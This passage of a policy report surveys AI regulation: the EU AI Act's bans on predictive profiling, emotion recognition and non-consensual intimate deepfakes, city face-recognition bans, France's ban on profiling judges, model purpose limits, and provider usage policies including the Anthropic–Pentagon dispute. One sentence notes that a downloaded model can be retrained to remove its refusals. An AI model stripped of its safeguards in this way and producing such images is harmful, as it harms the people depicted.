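A system that qualifies for the exemption counts as high-risk if law enforcement is meant to use it. The relevant high-risk entry covers only assessments of people by or for law enforcement, so software that scores streets and a company's fraud checks on its own customers can be neither banned nor high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* is therefore too broad when it states that any system that fails to meet all the ban's conditions will be high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security.

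Police using a high-risk system would have to assign trained staff who have the authority to overrule it and who guard against trusting it too readily. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that come with high-risk status for uses that include law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a developer that adds enough facts to a profile can avoid the ban without taking on the duties meant to replace it.

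Other laws still apply in the meantime. The Dutch justice ministry told the country's probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a program that predicts reoffending, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The service had used it about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the program relied on outdated data and breached privacy law.

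### Enforcement since February 2025

For eighteen months, the bans were in force but the EU had few means of enforcing them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) acknowledged in May that the enforcement rules would start only on 2 August 2026 and that member states were still appointing authorities, though the deadline had been August 2025. As of March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

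*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on prohibited practices since 2 August. National authorities handle most systems that are not built on a provider's own general-purpose model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, but enforcement is too new for this to show much about whether companies comply.

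Lack of experience has also been a reason not to extend the bans. During the Commission's review, several respondents asked it to forbid emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission declined for now because it had no evidence that the duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet begun, would be insufficient there.

### Emotion products under other names

Many companies were selling emotion recognition to employers before the ban. *Emotion AI Will Not Fix Workplace* cites an analysis of 229 vendors. Call centres use such products to judge whether an agent sounds stressed or friendly.

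The legal test is whether a tool infers emotion from biometric data. Software may count negative words in a written chat, but it may not infer from an agent's voice that the agent is angry. Fisher (2026) points out in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* that a product sold as "sentiment analysis" could do either, so the vendor's label doesn't show whether the product is legal.

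The evidence of relabelling is weak. In April, Scott (2026) claimed in *EU AI Act Shock* that some vendors had quietly removed emotion features from their European versions, that others still sold them, and that some called theirs "expression detection". The article names no vendors. Those using the "expression detection" label may be hoping to use a real distinction, since a tool is allowed to note that someone is smiling as long as it does not conclude that they are happy.

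A single program often analyses both voices on a call. Inferring the agent's emotions is illegal, while inferring the customer's is a high-risk use. An employer can comply by switching off the agent's results, but the program can still calculate them. An inspector would therefore need to examine the program's settings and logs as well as what managers see on their screens.

### A legal duty to restrict outputs

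On 2 December 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It applies to generated content rather than predictions, but it makes restricting an AI system's output a legal duty.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the new ban. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make the banned material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. Organisations that use a system break the law only if they use it to make that material.

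The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards in its explanatory recitals, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. It lets providers develop models capable of producing the forbidden output, and treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of that output, which is easier to achieve than reliable prevention. Providers must fix reported workarounds. However, retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably counts as a significant modification, and the original provider might not be responsible.

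The Commission had already used another law, the Digital Services Act, against similar images. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X after manipulated sexual images linked to X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

### Face recognition bans and borrowed searches

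Some US cities have banned their police from using face recognition altogether. San Francisco forbade its departments to use it in 2019, and Boston, Austin and others followed in 2020. Supporters point to people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false match. Police departments reply that a match is only a lead, and that some violent crimes will go unsolved without face recognition.

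In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco officers had done so at least five times, without finding a match, according to their department. Austin officers had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force, some of which seemed to identify a suspect.

San Francisco's law already covered this. It forbids departments to use face recognition or information obtained from it, except information they did not request. A police spokesman admitted that the requests were unauthorised, but the department faced no consequences from the city, so the problem was weak enforcement rather than the law's wording.

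The Post found records of only eighteen requests from two large cities over several years, so the bans may have prevented many more searches than they failed to stop. But officers might have made other requests by phone without leaving a record. Police can also use software such as Veritone's Track to follow people by their clothes.

New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022 to let police search for suspects in violent crimes. The Post reported in May 2025 that a privately run camera network had been sending officers live alerts when it recognised people on a watch list, which appeared to break the city's rules.

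### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019, France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges or court clerks in order to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A few years earlier, the lawyer Michaël Benesty had helped create a website, Supra Legem, that compared how often individual judges rejected foreigners' appeals against expulsion.

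France's Constitutional Council upheld the law. It accepted that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and encourage people to choose a court strategically. Critics objected that judges exercise public power, and that the ban could prevent researchers from discovering whether some are biased. Both concerns are reasonable, but the law applies to careful studies of discrimination as well as to companies that sell advice on which judges to avoid.

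There is little evidence of the law's effect. There seems to be no published case of a prosecution for profiling a judge. French legal technology companies still sell statistics on how courts decide, and a law firm could privately compile figures on judges from published decisions without anyone noticing. The law restricts the reuse of names, so averages for whole courts probably remain legal. But if a small court has only one family judge, its average for family cases is also that judge's average.

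### Purpose limits for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a more general rule in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024). They are concerned about models trained for one purpose and reused for another. For example, researchers might train a model on patients' data to detect depression, and a company might later use it to screen job applicants. The GDPR may not prevent this if the finished model is anonymous.

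Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that anyone who trains a model would have to define its purpose and restrict its use to that purpose. The rule would protect job applicants who had no connection with the original research, whereas ordinary data protection mainly gives rights to people whose data is involved. They are also concerned about anonymised training data, because a company that obtained the data could train a similar model itself.

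In the example, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would probably apply to a detector that analyses applicants' voices, but not to one that reads their written answers. The second detector would be a high-risk recruitment system, which the employer could use if it met the duties that apply from December 2027. A company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, but it does not need permission from the original developer's patients.

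General-purpose models are the main difficulty for the proposal, because a single language model can summarise letters, write programs and detect signs of depression. A purpose as broad as "answering questions" would restrict almost nothing, while a narrow one would forbid most of what people use the model for. Regulators could instead apply the limit to each product built on the model, but they would have to monitor a very large number of them.

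Violations would also be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to show that the hiring tool came from the clinic's model. The company could have trained a new model on the clinic model's answers, which would leave no copy of the original weights to find. Records of who received a model, and for what purpose, would help only where companies kept them honestly. The rule could also block useful changes, such as adapting the detector for suicide prevention. An exception for compatible purposes would allow such changes, but it would bring back the flexible test that organisations now mostly apply to themselves.

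The proposal suits specialised models much better. The hospital could state that its ten-weight model is for planning treatment, and a court could then stop an insurer from using it to set premiums.

### Restrictions in providers' usage policies

AI companies also limit by contract how customers may use their models, and these terms can apply in countries that have no such law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from inferring people's emotions at work or school, or predicting crime solely from a person's traits or profile. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids predictive policing.

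A provider that discovers misuse can enforce its policy by closing the user's account. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would warn the authorities about travel by Uyghurs and other people considered "high-risk". The ban could not prevent anyone from building the system with another company's model or a downloaded one.

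Cloud providers may see even less. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content during its review, so it depended partly on journalists to learn of the breach. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

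### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A government customer can also reject the restrictions. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

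Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the military lawfully uses a product.

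Each side had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a private company's managers, and an army needs to know that a system will stay available during an operation. But a promise to obey the law gives little protection against uses the law has not yet addressed, which was Amodei's concern about purchased data.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended for threats such as foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law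 while it considered the case.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. It accepted the wording about lawful use but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism that the terms were too loose, it added an explicit clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could withhold its model, but the department could still get similar capabilities from a competitor, under terms negotiated with that competitor.
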